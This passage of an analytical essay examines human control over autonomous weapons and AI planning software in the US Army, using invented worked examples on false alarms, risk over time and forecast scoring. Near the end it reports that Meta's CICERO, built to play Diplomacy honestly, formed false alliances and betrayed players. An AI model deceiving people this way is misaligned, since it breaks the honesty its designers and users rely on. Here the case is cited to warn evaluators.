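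The definition explicitly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, so a button that stops the attack doesn't change the category. The definition also doesn't mention AI. The Phalanx, a 1970s gun that defends warships at close range, qualifies without any AI because it searches for and fires at objects that match preset criteria, such as speed and angle of approach.

The word "select" remains hard to apply because every guided weapon follows parameters that people chose in advance. Schraagen therefore uses a distinction by Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz. The user of an ordinary guided munition knows the specific target, while the user of an autonomous weapon knows only the class of target and the general area. Their example is the Harpy, which flies a search pattern and dives into a target of the specified class.

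By this definition, a Phalanx firing at a missile and a V2U searching for targets over a market belong in the same category, although a mistake is far more likely over the market. The category depends on who selects the target, not on how uncertain the selection is, so a commander who wants to match a machine's freedom to uncertainty also needs a way to measure that uncertainty.

International talks have had similar trouble with their central term. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish of the British defence ministry's laboratory, describes several years of discussion in the UN group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons. Human control was a central focus, but as of 2024 states hadn't agreed on how to define it. Some had objected that "meaningful human control" was too ambiguous to write into law. A newer term, "nominal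 human control", refers to cases where a person's role satisfies a policy but the person lacks the time, understanding or power to affect the result.

Britain opposes weapons that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". "Context-appropriate" is close to the matching rule because it lets the amount of control vary with the system and its surroundings, though someone must still work out what a given context requires.

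### Narrowing the context

The matching rule normally means reducing a machine's freedom until it suits the uncertainty, but a commander can also keep the freedom and reduce the uncertainty. Boardman and McNeish describe how a chain of command can limit where and when a system operates and how it behaves, with preset responses to particular situations and criteria for aborting. Aegis crews do something similar with their conditional rules.

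An invented comparison shows how much the context matters. A navy launches a munition that searches a patch of sea for one type of warship radar. Elsewhere, an army sends a drone over a town to look for people who seem to be carrying weapons. Both weapons attack the first thing they flag:

| | Radar-seeking munition at sea | Person-seeking drone in a town |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets in the area | 1 warship | 20 fighters |
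| Others in the area | 5 merchant ships | 4,000 residents outdoors |
| Chance of flagging a real target | 90% | 80% |
| Chance of flagging one of the others | 0.1% | 2% |
| Expected correct alarms | 0.9 | 16 |
| Expected false alarms | 0.005 | 80 |
| Share of alarms that are false | 0.6% | 83% |

If the drone meets people in random order, the chance that it attacks a resident is about five in six. Even with a much better sensor that matched the munition's 0.1% false-alarm rate, the drone would flag about four residents along with 16 fighters, so one alarm in five would be false.

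*Target type* makes the largest difference here. Few things at sea emit the same signal as a particular warship's radar, but a man with a rifle looks much like a man with a spade. According to Bondar in the Kyiv Independent, drone software in Ukraine can tell a tank from a person but cannot reliably tell a soldier from a civilian. If the army restricts its drone to attacking tanks, the 4,000 residents are no longer possible targets, though their cars may be, and anyone standing next to a tank is still in danger.

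A person can also stop being a lawful target within a second, by surrendering or by being too badly wounded to fight. A warship can surrender too, and its crew can announce this by radio, but a munition that can recognise only a radar would not detect the message.

*Area* is a less obvious limit. Searching a smaller area reduces the share of false alarms only if the mix of people changes. If the army halves the area and the mix stays the same, the drone will flag eight fighters and 40 residents, and 83% of its alarms will still be false. Over a trench line with 20 fighters and two civilians, the expected number of false alarms falls to 0.04 and their share to about 0.25%. The commander therefore needs intelligence on who is there, which no setting on the drone can replace.

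A limit on *duration* restricts how many ships or people can enter the area after someone last checked it, and how far the weapon can stray.

*The number of attacks* matters because copies of the same software make the same mistakes. Twenty munitions, each with a 0.6% chance of error, would make about 0.1 wrong attacks on average, but their errors are unlikely to be independent. If a neutral navy's frigate carries the same radar as the target and sails into the area, all 20 may dive at it. Releasing two at a time, and checking the results before releasing the next pair, limits the wrong attacks to two.

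The limits also make these weapons less effective. A warship can escape the munition by switching off its radar until the search ends, and an enemy who learns the boundaries of the search area can stay outside them. Abort criteria work only for conditions that the sensor can measure. A drone can break off its attack when it loses its bearings or exceeds its time limit, but it can't detect that a ceasefire has begun.

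In Zaporizhzhia, the drone was limited to one small area and one type of object, about as tight a context as a commander could set. This may have made it easier for the software to find a propane tank, but it didn't protect the people at the filling station, because the limits confined the attack to a civilian place. Narrowing the context reduces uncertainty about whether a machine will find its assigned target, but doesn't resolve whether the attack should have been ordered.

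### Limits set before launch, and what happens after it

Boardman and McNeish, like Kuntz, treat limits set in advance as a real form of human control. It may be the only kind available, for example when there are more systems than people to watch them. Schraagen goes further and argues that weapons have no autonomy, only "bounded autonomy", because people program the parameters and switch the system on. These bounds make meaningful control possible.

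The objection is that conditions can change after launch, for example if refugees reach the emptied training ground. The drone can also make errors, and UNN's expert warns that an error during an unsupervised flight of 200 kilometres could make it a threat to friendly forces or civilians. Boardman and McNeish accept part of this objection, since they say control in advance must account for moral, ethical and legal contingencies.

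Both sides are right about some weapons, and a rough calculation shows which. Suppose that changes serious enough to make the attack wrong occur at random, at an average rate of *r* per hour. The chance of at least one such change within *t* hours is

1 − e^(−*rt*)

At sea, one such change might occur every ten hours on average. The chance of one is then about 3% during a 20-minute search and 45% over six hours. In the town, there might be one every ten minutes, as people come out of a shelter or a family stops to help a wounded man. The chance over 20 minutes is then 86%. A commander who wants to keep the risk below 5% could let the munition search at sea for about half an hour, but the drone in the town for only about half a minute.

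The rates are invented, and a commander would have to estimate them from surveillance of the area. But the calculation suggests that limits set beforehand preserve real control when the facts behind them stay true for longer than the flight. By that standard, terminal guidance is usually relatively safe, because a pilot who locks on from 500 metres has seen the target about 20 seconds before impact, although someone can still run into the road in that time.

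Limits also rest on error rates from tests, which may not hold where the weapons are used. Schraagen compares autonomous weapons with self-driving cars, which did well in sunny California and Arizona but struggled with broken traffic lights and with guessing other road users' intentions.

Limits set in advance can make responsibility easier to assign. If the Ukrainian account of Zaporizhzhia is right, whoever chose a filling station and propane tanks as targets is responsible for sending an explosive there, whatever the software did in the last few seconds. Responsibility is less clear when a drone hits something outside the class of targets its operator set. The operator, the programmer and the officer who accepted the test results can then blame one another, unless somebody recorded in advance who was answerable for which limit.

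Azhnyuk gave NPR a blunter reason for letting machines decide. If Russia uses AI to make decisions in microseconds and Ukraine insists on human decisions that take minutes, hours or days, he said, Ukraine will lose the war and with it any chance to argue about ethics. But an attack drone spends minutes flying to its target, so choosing the target in microseconds saves little time. The drone gains independence from its radio link, which a cable or an earlier lock on the target can sometimes provide while a person still makes the choice.

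His argument is stronger for interceptors, the drones that Ukraine builds to bring down Russian Shahed attack drones. The targets are fast, have begun to manoeuvre and can appear almost anywhere over a large country. As with Iron Dome, a mistake in airspace closed to other aircraft will probably waste only an interceptor, although debris can fall on people below. The Kyiv Independent counts interception among the most promising uses of AI in the war. At the time of its report, most Ukrainian interceptors still had a human pilot and no AI.

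## Plans and estimates of enemy intent written by AI

A plan is harder to check than a drone strike, because it rests on an estimate of what the enemy means to do. If a drone hits the wrong truck, someone can often confirm the mistake by inspecting the wreck. The US Army is experimenting with language models that draft plans. It is also building Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the network and software that its headquarters will use to follow a battle and give orders.

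### What NGC2 does and who decides

Older command systems each served one function, such as artillery, logistics or airspace, according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders*. NGC2 brings their data together. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), an audit for the US Congress, describes four layers in NGC2: radios and satellites that carry the data, computers at the front and in the cloud that store it, a common data layer that supplies it to every application, and the applications that show it to soldiers.

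AI in the system already nominates targets. In exercises in Colorado, the 4th Infantry Division trained models to search sensor data for targets, and the commander reviewed the results and decided whether to order fire (Heininger, 2025, *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*).

Planning applications deal with less certain material. The division used planning software from Onebrief, a company that advertises AI agents and continuous wargaming. Pfaff expects systems like NGC2 to move from describing a situation to proposing decisions. In its account of its largest test, the Army doesn't say whether a language model drafted any of the plans. If a language model drafts plans, a person will still formally decide, but the model will influence which options the commander considers and what the commander believes about the enemy.

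That test took place in the Mojave Desert in July 2026, with about 10,000 soldiers and a live opposing force. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) reports that soldiers found the live location tracking and some AI applications useful. But equipment overheated, connections dropped fairly often, and some applications didn't show all the data soldiers needed. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) adds that some soldiers kept whiteboard maps as a backup while they learned to use their tablets. The division's commander called the system "functional but not optimized".

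The Army is expanding NGC2 anyway. III Armored Corps was receiving the baseline version in September, after two divisions had experimented with the system for more than a year (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). I Corps, which oversees troops across the Indo-Pacific, hopes to have the system throughout its units by the end of fiscal 2027 if the money arrives (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*).

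Dropped connections matter more when software writes an estimate from the data. A soldier whose map shows no enemy units south of a river may remember that the southern radio relay failed an hour ago, but a language model given the same map could write confidently that the south is clear. Army evaluators reported after a test in early 2026 that the communications layer was resilient but not under full stress, and GAO says later tests will simulate poor connections.

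An enemy could also interfere with the data. Reuters' *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025) reports that an internal Army memo in September 2025 said the NGC2 prototype should be treated as a "very high risk". The memo found that any authorised user could reach all the data, that the system kept no log of activity, and that an adversary might have gained lasting access without anyone noticing, according to Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*. If an intruder could also change a few reports, a language model might use them to produce a plausible but wrong estimate, and staff would struggle to trace the error without a log.

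The Army says it has mitigated the risks, as Pomerleau reports in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. Anduril, one of the main contractors, said the memo described an outdated version, and Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. In more recent testing, monitoring tools automatically isolated an application that was behaving unusually. These accounts suggest that security has improved, but they come from the Army and its suppliers.

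### Why a plan is harder to score than a tank

Armies usually trust software because tests have shown it to be accurate in the conditions where they expect to use it. Pfaff accepts this standard for software that identifies enemy vehicles, but not for software that writes plans and forecasts. A plan may fail even if it was the best one available, or succeed even if it rested on a coincidence in the data.

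Suppose one plan gives a division a 60% chance of taking a town and another gives it 45%. Even the better plan fails four times in ten. If staff initially think the software is equally likely to have produced either plan, a victory raises the chance that it produced the better one from 50% to only 57%. By a standard statistical calculation, staff would need roughly 70 comparable battles to tell reliably whether the software writes plans with a 60% or a 45% chance of success.

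High accuracy can also mislead when the important events are rare. If an enemy attacks on two nights out of 100, software that always predicts a quiet night is right 98% of the time but misses both attacks. Pfaff makes the related point that models with excellent statistical records may be poor at predicting unusual events.

Some forecasts can still be scored, such as whether the enemy will cross the northern bridge before dawn, because staff will know the outcome by morning. The Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the enemy crosses and 0.49 if it doesn't. A model must average below 0.25 to do better than always forecasting 50%.

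Forecasts of enemy intent are hard to check because staff act on them. If a division destroys a bridge because the model predicted a crossing, the enemy can't cross there and a correct forecast looks wrong. A correct forecast can also look wrong if the enemy meant to cross but changed its mind.

An exercise can avoid both problems. Testers can withhold some forecasts from the staff until the exercise is over, and the opposing force's commander can write down the plan each evening, so that forecasts of intent can be checked against it. Pfaff's distinction between puzzles and mysteries is therefore less fixed than it looks, at least in training. However, a model that predicts an American officer playing the enemy may not be able to predict a real enemy.

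### Pfaff's measures of fit

Pfaff proposes judging fit instead of reliability. Fit is how well people, software and procedures together suit their operating environment. A system fits if it helps commanders understand the situation and adapt to it, even when nobody can prove each output is right.

Pfaff divides fit into three parts and suggests measures for each:

| Part | Measure | What staff would examine |
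|---|---|---|
| Representational | Fidelity | Whether the picture is accurate, current and detailed enough |
| | Efficiency and survivability | How much power and bandwidth the system needs, and whether its signals reveal its position |
| | Scalability and flexibility | Whether it can absorb new kinds of data |
| | Anomaly and trend detection | How many real anomalies it finds and how many false ones it reports |
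| | Uncertainty representation | Whether it makes the limits of its knowledge visible |
| | Intelligibility | Whether its output helps people understand the situation |
| Inferential | Plausibility | How well an explanation accounts for the evidence |
| | Coherence | Whether the explanation is consistent with itself and with existing knowledge |
| | Contextual fit | Whether it follows the factors that matter now |
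| | Action-guiding value | Whether it reduces uncertainty enough for the commander to act |
| Output and adaptive | Output quality | Whether decisions are appropriate, correct, timely and consistent |
| | Feedback responsiveness | Whether the system learns from new information and results |
| | Reassessment capacity | Whether it considers other plans and other goals |

Staff would score these measures in every planning cycle and track how the scores change. A falling score might mean that the system's model of the battlefield is no longer accurate.

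Some of the measures are ordinary tests of accuracy. For anomalies, Pfaff suggests the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of reported anomalies that are real) and recall (the share of real anomalies that the software reports):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If software reports 50 anomalies, 30 of them real, and misses another ten real ones, its precision is 60%, its recall is 75% and its F1 score is about 0.67. Fit therefore still depends partly on reliability. The F1 score also weights precision and recall equally, although missing an ambush usually does more harm than investigating a harmless convoy.

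The inferential measures are the main departure. They deal with abductive reasoning, the search for the explanation that best accounts for incomplete evidence. To measure plausibility, staff list competing explanations (including an unremarkable one), weight the evidence where appropriate, and score how well each explanation accounts for it.

In an invented example, enemy vehicles near a river are driving unusually far apart and their radios have gone quiet. Bridging equipment has moved forward, but fuel trucks are heading to the rear. A language model concludes that the enemy is about to attack across the river. The staff add two other explanations. They give each explanation +1 for evidence that it accounts for, −1 for evidence that contradicts it and 0 otherwise, then multiply by the weight:

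| Evidence | Weight | Attack | Withdrawal | Routine movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles far apart | 1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Radios quiet | 1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Bridging equipment forward | 2 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Fuel trucks to the rear | 1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| **Weighted total** | | **3** | **1** | **1** |

Attack scores higher than withdrawal only because the staff gave double weight to the bridging equipment. With a weight of 1, the two tie at 2. If the equipment turns out to be a decoy and the staff remove it from the table, withdrawal leads by 3 to 1. The exercise helps by showing the staff what to look at again. It doesn't show how likely an attack is, and a total of 3 has no meaning outside the table.

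A language model's output can also seem plausible just because it is coherent, and Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* that this coherence can hide weak grounding in evidence. If the model both selects the evidence and writes the explanation, the two will naturally match. Staff could reduce this problem by listing the evidence themselves before they read the model's conclusion.

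### What staff can measure before a battle

Staff can measure much of representational fit in advance. In an exercise, they can compare the known positions of their own vehicles with those on the screen. They can disconnect a radio relay and see whether the software marks the area as unknown or reports it as empty. They can also score explanations against the opposing commander's written intentions.

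Output quality, by contrast, can be fully assessed only after the commander has carried out the decision. Pfaff concedes this but argues that a commander needs only a good enough fit, meaning a better one than any competitor's. That standard makes sense, but it depends on how well the enemy's system fits, which nobody can measure by testing in an American desert.

Pfaff compares the standard to a predator that needs to catch only enough prey to survive. The comparison fits frequent decisions where an army can recover from a mistake, but fits badly when one mistake could destroy a brigade or kill the people in a village, since later successes don't make up for that.

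The measurements can also go out of date. Lou and colleagues point out that an AI agent's behaviour may change when its developers update the model, give it new tools or alter its instructions, sometimes without the users' knowledge. NGC2's suppliers ship updates continuously, so a score from July may describe software the division no longer uses in October. Someone would have to repeat at least a few standard tests after each update.

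### When a reliable machine makes people careless

Pfaff takes from Zerilli and colleagues the argument that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable. People's attention may wander and their skills may decline. They may also be too slow to follow what the software does, and they may trust a usually reliable system even though they know it sometimes fails. Pfaff notes that the evidence on attention is mixed.

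For image labels, the paradox holds only within limits. In the earlier example, the software had a 20% error rate, and 2% of labels were still wrong after alert analysts checked them. If the software's error rate falls to 5% but analysts start to miss half of the errors, 2.5% of labels will be wrong after checking, so the better software makes the team slightly worse. In steady conditions, software with an error rate below 2% is always safer than the original team, even if people stop checking altogether.

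Nobody knows the error rate for plans, so nobody can tell whether the improvement is large enough. Staff can still test part of the check by hiding factual mistakes in a plan, such as a bridge too weak for tanks or a convoy with too little fuel, and counting how many the planners find.

If the model keeps getting such facts right, planners may find the rest of the plan harder to question. Suppose each draft contains 40 statements about distances, fuel and bridges, and planners find all 40 correct week after week. They may begin to trust a 41st statement, that the enemy will withdraw if it loses the town, although the model's skill with maps is no evidence for it.

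Pfaff leaves the paradox in place and would have people spend more of their time challenging and interpreting the software's output, with displays that make uncertainty visible. This is sensible, but it relies on people staying good at judging situations while doing less of the work of putting the picture together.

Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the Army Research Laboratory, describe existing practices that might help. In a confirmation briefing, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent and explain how their plan serves it. In a back briefing, they go through details such as routes, risks and resources. These briefings reassure the commander that the subordinates have thought the plan through.

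If a language model can write the plan, a fluent briefing is weaker evidence that the officer has thought about it, because the officer may only be reading it out. A commander could recover some of that evidence by asking the officer questions away from the screen, such as which report would make them abandon the plan. Madison and colleagues see a wider risk that people end up supervising AI output they don't understand well enough to change.

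### Tests of speed and tests of quality

The Army Research Laboratory has built an experimental planning tool, COA-GPT, which uses generative AI to draft courses of action, the alternative plans staff compare before a commander chooses one. Leaders can draw on a shared map to show the software what they intend. The laboratory took the tool to the July 2026 exercise, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, and hopes it will cut planning time from hours or days to seconds.

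The announcement includes no results on the quality of the plans. Onebrief, the vendor, likewise says that planning teams in the 4th Infantry Division "finished in minutes what used to take hours". That claim is about speed, which Pfaff calls easy to measure, unlike quality.

A useful trial would compare plans from staff with and without the software, and have experienced officers judge them without knowing which plans were made with it. It would also have to run the same problem many times, because language models usually choose words partly at random and can produce different plans from the same question.

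Suppose a model is run 20 times on the same situation and predicts a northern crossing in 14 runs (70%) and a southern one in six. The 70% is how often this model gives that answer to this wording, not the chance that the enemy will go north. Even that frequency is uncertain, because 20 runs leave a 95% range of about 48% to 85%. All 20 runs might agree and still be wrong if they rely on the same decoy.

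The variation matters most when several headquarters use the software separately. If two neighbouring divisions each ask it once, there is a 42% chance that one prepares for a northern crossing and the other for a southern one. Each staff sees a single well-written answer and no sign of disagreement. A commander would learn more from seeing both predictions, with the assumptions behind each, than from seeing only the more common one.

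The results of a trial also need careful reading, because software can win in ways its designers didn't intend. Pfaff gives the example of CICERO, an AI agent that Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy. Meta designed it to play honestly, but it formed false alliances and betrayed players who had left themselves open to attack. Testers who counted only victories would have recorded this as good planning.

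### How much freedom to allow

In other work, the Army can give a machine more freedom as evidence builds up. Army Cyber Command uses AI agents to help run and defend its networks. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that people check the agents' work every day, retrain the agents when necessary and decide which tasks they might eventually do alone. For now, a person stays in the loop for every task. This approach works best for tasks with frequent results that people can check. A headquarters may make only a handful of major plans in a campaign, each for a different situation, so the record of results grows far too slowly for this approach.

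Pfaff's measures don't fill this gap, because they don't specify how much freedom a given score justifies. Action-guiding value comes closest, but it compares an explanation with the commander's threshold for acting, which depends on the risk and has to be set separately.

A commander can get it in the same way as the error limit for an attack, by working backwards from the action. With a loss of *L* if the estimate is wrong and a gain of *G* if it is right, the chance that it is right must exceed *L* / (*L* + *G*). These values are invented:

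| Action if the model predicts a northern crossing | *L* | *G* | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a drone to look at the bridge | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Move an artillery battery within range | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| Commit the reserve to the north | 60 | 20 | 75% |

The staff can't measure the chance that the model is right, but they may all agree that it is above 5% while disagreeing about whether it reaches 75%. The software could then be free to redirect the drone by itself, but not to move the reserve. The staff can use the matching rule without a confidence score like the one Lowrance and colleagues' controller needs, because the software's freedom depends on how bad the estimate would have to be for the action to be a mistake.

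Even sending drones to search can distort the next estimate of enemy intent, because the plan influences where they look before the find step of the kill chain begins. Suppose the enemy has 20 vehicles on each side of the river, and each drone finds two. If the software sends eight of the division's ten drones north, they find 16 vehicles there, while the other two find four in the south. The next estimate then appears to confirm a northern attack, although the enemy's forces are evenly divided. Lou and colleagues warn that repeated updating between people and AI agents can increase a divergence instead of correcting it. Staff can guard against this by dividing the number of vehicles found in each area by the number of drones that searched it, and by keeping some drones over areas where the model predicts no enemy forces.
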